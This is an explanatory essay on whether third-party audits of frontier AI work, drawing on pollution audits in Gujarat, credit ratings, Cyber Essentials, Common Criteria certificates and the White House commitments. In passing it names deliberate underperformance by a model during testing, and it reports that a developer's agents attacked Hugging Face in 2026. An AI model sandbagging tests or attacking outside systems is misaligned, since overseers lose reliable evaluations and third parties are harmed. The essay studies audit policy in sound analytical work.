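Continuous monitoring would catch changes between tests. A doctor could check 20 randomly chosen summaries a day in less than two hours. If an update raised the failure rate to 2%, the doctor would have a 94% chance of finding at least one missed allergy within a week. But even with a good model that had a 0.1% failure rate, the doctor would find a miss in about one week out of eight. The hospital group would therefore need a rule for deciding whether misses were due to chance or to a bad update, and a rule that required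 more evidence would take longer to detect a bad update.

Monitoring also happens after release, so some patients may suffer from a failure before anyone notices it. The auditor needs continuing access to medical records, which raises privacy concerns, and its connection could give thieves another way into Larkfield's systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest hardware that only sends data out to the auditors, so that nobody can use the link to send commands back. Daily sampling seems worthwhile for a summary tool, but it wouldn't detect a rare disaster until the disaster happened, so auditors would have to monitor the safeguards instead.

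### Criteria without an agreed standard

Brundage and colleagues concede that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is both detailed enough and universally accepted. The main gaps are these:

- **Attackers.** In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND defined five types of attacker and a matching level of protection for each. Auditors still have no agreed rule for deciding which level a particular model needs.
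- **Acceptable failure rates.** Nobody has settled how often a general-purpose model may fail at a given task, or how to choose a fair sample of tasks for a model with millions of uses.
- **Material changes.** Accountants have conventions for deciding when an error in a company's books is large enough to matter. AI auditors do not have one for deciding when an update needs a new audit.
- **Effort.** No accepted rule determines how much work testers must do to rule out weak testing or deliberate underperformance by the model.
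- **Access.** Terms for interviews, internal messages and withheld documents vary from one contract to the next.

Standards for evaluators' independence are more developed. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and includes rules on access.

NIST is drafting a standard on testing AI. According to the outline, it will be a general framework that helps organisations design their own tests, and it will not prescribe methods because these are changing too fast.

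## Do voluntary audits change what companies do?

Audits of frontier AI developers are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence on whether audits work comes from older industries. In the most careful study, of polluting factories in India, whether audits were reliable depended largely on how the plants hired their auditors.

### An experiment with factory auditors

Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, has required plants with high pollution potential to hire outside auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year. The rules barred audit firms from checking the same plant for more than three years running and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, and some auditors evidently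 skipped the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report on a two-year trial of a different system, which they ran with the regulator. The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
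2. A central fund, instead of the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came close to the engineers' earned more than the others.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true share was 59%.

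Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimated reduction. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, their estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations.

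The share of pollution readings within the legal limit was 57% under the old system and less than three percentage points higher under the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because of how the regulator penalized violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have cut pollution only when an honest report could bring a heavy penalty.

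The law required both groups of plants to have audits, so the experiment compared good audits with bad ones and did not test the effect of having none. The researchers also made the changes all at once, so nobody knows how much assigning auditors at random would achieve alone. The bonus for accuracy probably mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when it began. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

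The lesson about auditors probably carries over to AI, because AI auditors would face the same temptation. The White House Accord lets each company pick its own auditor, while under the proposed federal clearinghouse, whoever pays the auditor would not choose it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, as AI auditors would.

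The fall in pollution carries over less well to AI. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later and compare the reading with a numerical limit, and the regulator could shut the plant. AI auditors have few agreed limits, and a second team can repeat a test only if the developer keeps the same version of the model. There are also too few frontier developers to rerun the experiment. If ten developers were split into two groups of five and each received one audit, Gujarat's rates would produce one or two false reports under the old system and probably none under the new, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

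### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The company that issues the debt usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages, which then lost much of their value.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to the conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The staff who monitored existing ratings judged these bundles more accurately than the staff who brought in business, and the gap predicted later downgrades, so people at the agency knew enough to do better. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the issuer and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed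 more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Neither study was an experiment, but the second compares ratings of the same company, so differences between companies can't explain its result. There is a fairly strong case for expecting something similar in AI, since a frontier auditor will also depend on a few large clients. An auditor's concern for its reputation may not prevent this, because the rating agencies were few and famous and their ratings were still unreliable. Duflo and colleagues do accept, however, that a concentrated market can improve incentives.

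After the financial crisis began, New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge for their ratings upfront. The state audit laws in Illinois and California similarly forbid fees that depend on the result. Under such rules, a company can still hire someone else next time if it dislikes the result.

### Do certificates prevent break-ins?

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations for five basic kinds of defence against common internet attacks. At the lower level, the organisation assesses itself and an outsider verifies the answers. The higher level adds independent tests.

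DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. Among the scheme's users, 82% were confident that its defences protected them, and 76% said they had gone on to do more than it required. These answers are weak evidence of the scheme's effect, because organisations that had never joined rated their understanding and confidence about as highly.

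The insurance figures are more impressive. DSIT reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister put the figure at 92% and said it proved that the scheme worked. *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the 92% figure under the words "More resilient".

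A gap this large could appear even if the certificate had no effect. Suppose careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless ones in 6%, whether or not they hold a certificate. If only careful firms join, certified firms will have a claim rate of 1%. If a fifth of the firms outside the scheme are also careful, the claim rate outside it will be 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6%, or 5%. Certified firms would then make 80% fewer claims only because of which firms joined.

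There is some evidence of such selection. Users told the evaluators that they would very probably have put the defences in place without the scheme, although the evaluators suspected overconfidence. But 35% said they first joined mainly because government contracts required it, so caution alone can't explain their membership. Comparing their claims with those of similar firms whose contracts had no such requirement would be a better test.

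The defences seem to work. DSIT cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the defences stopped 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet, while an unprotected system stopped none. It is unclear how many organisations have the defences because of the certificate.

A developer could use a similar scheme to protect model weights from ordinary criminals, but it would do little against a foreign intelligence service. Insurers will also have far fewer claims from frontier developers than from British businesses, so they will take longer to learn which defences matter.

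### Certified products with known flaws

The Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products, is a closer match for AI auditing because skilled laboratories spend months or years examining complicated products. The vendor chooses and pays for the laboratory's work, and a national body reviews it.

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) used software to match certified products with a public American database of security flaws. Of 1,631 active certificates, 88 (about 5%) covered a product with at least one known flaw. The true number is probably higher, because the software was built to avoid false matches and smartcard makers rarely report flaws to that database. Without the same figure for comparable uncertified products, we can't tell whether certification helps.

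More worryingly, about 41% of the flaws were already public before the certification date. Some of these may have been in parts of the product that the laboratory did not have to examine. The other 59% became public after certification, which is unsurprising because the test was done at one point in time.

Janovsky and colleagues also found that products certified at higher levels of scrutiny had less severe flaws (a correlation of −0.28, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none) but almost the same number of them (−0.02). This may be because deeper examination catches the worst mistakes, or because vendors who pay for it build better products to start with.

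Drawing on his experience as an evaluator, Patel (2026) explains in *SoK* that vendors can resolve a laboratory's findings in more than one way. If a product lacks a required feature, the vendor may have to write new firmware, which improves the product. But if the vendor's document lists twelve encryption options and the laboratory finds nine, the vendor can correct the document. This makes the certificate accurate but leaves the product no more secure than before. Patel worked at one American laboratory and doesn't estimate how often each outcome occurs.

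*Chain of trust* (2024), another study of these certificates, found that some vendors responded to a newly discovered flaw by narrowing what the certificate covered instead of fixing the flaw and seeking a new certificate. It also notes that certified products may gain safeguards that their uncertified counterparts lack. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates issued after flaws were discovered. According to several of these updates, the flaw was outside the certified part of the product, but the reasoning is in a report that the public can't see.

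Under the Illinois law, an AI developer that can't keep a promise in its safety framework will be able to either improve its practice or weaken the promise. Anyone evaluating whether AI audits work will therefore need to count improvements in practice separately from edits to the framework.

### Scoring the White House promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, protect unreleased weights and label AI-generated sound and images, but the White House set up no system to check whether they did.

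In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence on each item. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%. The companies did far better on some items than on others.

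| Promise | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses the model is unsuitable for | 15 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 |

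Protection of model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit the 17% in its abstract.) A company could protect its weights well without publishing anything about it, so a zero does not prove neglect. Some signatories also hardly develop models. But Meta, which does, was among the 11, and other companies published something about their precautions.

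All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them, but only Anthropic showed that it had a programme against insider threats, which few customers would notice. This suggests that companies keep the promises that suit their business, at least in public.

The study measured behaviour at only one time, so it can't show how much the commitments changed it. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the gap is a selection effect. A record of each company's earlier practices would have helped, but the White House did not ask for one.

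### What followed the Seoul summit

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Twenty companies signed. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework. Publishing one is the easiest part of the promise to check and probably takes the least effort.

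Companies' published safety frameworks are not much help to an auditor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria for finding, analysing, treating and governing risks. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues say may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do in a given case or check afterwards whether it kept its word.

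Assessing a safety framework is different from checking whether a company follows it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it often remains unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. By May 2025, Anthropic and the technology company G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews of their compliance. METR has since reviewed an Anthropic risk report, and outside teams have begun work inside OpenAI.

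The clearest changes at AI companies have followed government institutes' tests of particular products. After such tests, OpenAI fixed faults in ChatGPT Agent and in its own biological safeguards. In both cases the testers identified a specific fault that OpenAI could fix without delaying a release. These cases do not show that a company would accept a finding that required it to stop selling a product.

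### Practice before law

Supporters of voluntary schemes argue that these schemes let people develop methods before a law fixes the details. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, but they are a good example of learning before legislating, because the regulator tried the new system on 233 plants before extending it to the whole state. AI safety frameworks have followed a similar path, from a voluntary promise in Seoul to a legal duty in Illinois.

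Gujarat's regulator learned from the pollution audit trial because engineers measured the true pollution, so everybody could see which auditors were wrong. The White House commitments had no equivalent check, and the government learned much less from them. Laws based on a voluntary scheme can also repeat its faults. The Illinois audits will rely on developers' own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found vagueness in those frameworks.

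The effect of voluntary audits on the timing of legislation is also uncertain. A voluntary scheme might make a law easier to write, or it might lead politicians to think they no longer need one. Britain still has no frontier AI law, but nobody can observe what its government would have done without the institute.

### The companies that stay away

A voluntary scheme may attract the organisations that need it least. Take-up of Cyber Essentials is low. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in 2024 that just over 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, or fewer than 1%.

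Making audits mandatory doesn't entirely solve this. In Gujarat, where a plant that skipped its audit risked closure, roughly 30% of the plants in the study submitted no report in a given year. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that the plants that didn't report under the old system included especially dirty ones.

Unlike British business, frontier AI has only a handful of important companies. The six highest scorers on the White House promises were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A scheme with only those six would cover a large share of the most capable models, which are also the most dangerous if something goes wrong. This is a good reply to the objection, but it doesn't help with developers of open-weight models in China, or with a company that leaves when it expects a bad result.

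The companies that join may still need substantial checking, because a company can keep its promises better than its competitors and still have serious problems that an outsider might find. OpenAI had the highest score for its conduct up to the end of 2024, but its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### False comfort

A certificate can make people feel safer than they are. Patel points out that a product can hold a Common Criteria certificate even if the laboratory never examined its most-used features. Among 53 organisations certified to the information-security standard ISO 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, DSIT's consultants found that 42% said they fully met only some of the basic technical controls in Cyber Essentials. The sample is small, but it suggests that an AI developer could show a hospital an ISO 27001 certificate without fully meeting those controls.

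Certification does not seem to have made organisations complacent. Cyber Essentials users rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never joined. The process may have taught them what could go wrong, or worried organisations may be more likely to apply.

The effect on customers is a bigger concern. Among Cyber Essentials users, 61% said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier, and 48% said they saved time checking certified suppliers. Saving time is one of the main benefits of certification, but only if the certificate covers what the customer cares about. If it doesn't, the customer has skipped a check and has nothing to replace it. Defenders of certificates can fairly say that many buyers would otherwise rely on advertising, which is worse. Evidence on how buyers of AI systems read certificates would help, especially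 on whether they notice the scope and expiry date.

### Buyers, insurers and courts

Customers can require an audit even when the law does not. The Cyber Essentials survey strongly suggests that this gets firms certified. Users said a third of the contracts they signed in the previous year required a certificate, and 15% had made it compulsory for their own suppliers. Yet after ten years of such pressure, the scheme had reached fewer than 1% of eligible organisations.

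Buyers are less reliable at making suppliers secure. The minister said organisations that require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. But in DSIT's survey, only 8% of users had noticed a reduction since using the scheme to manage their suppliers' risks, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge. The American government requires Common Criteria certificates for national security systems, and Patel describes vendors that choose a set of requirements to get into a market before checking whether their product can meet them. Purchasing rules for AI would probably have the same effect, so a government that buys only certified models should care a lot about what the certificate covers.

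Insurers can adjust their prices as claims come in, which rewards clients whose defences work. But insurers have no claims to learn from when a type of catastrophe has never happened, and they may exclude it from coverage.

The effect of legal liability is harder to judge because none of these studies measured it. Gujarat is a partial comparison, since plants there reduced their pollution where they faced the heaviest penalties. A developer that expected to lose a large lawsuit might also act on an auditor's warning, particularly if the warning could later be used in court. But the risk of creating such evidence could also make the developer reluctant to commission an audit. Developers also have few past cases to help them predict what a court would do, whereas plants in Gujarat could see how the regulator treated their neighbours.
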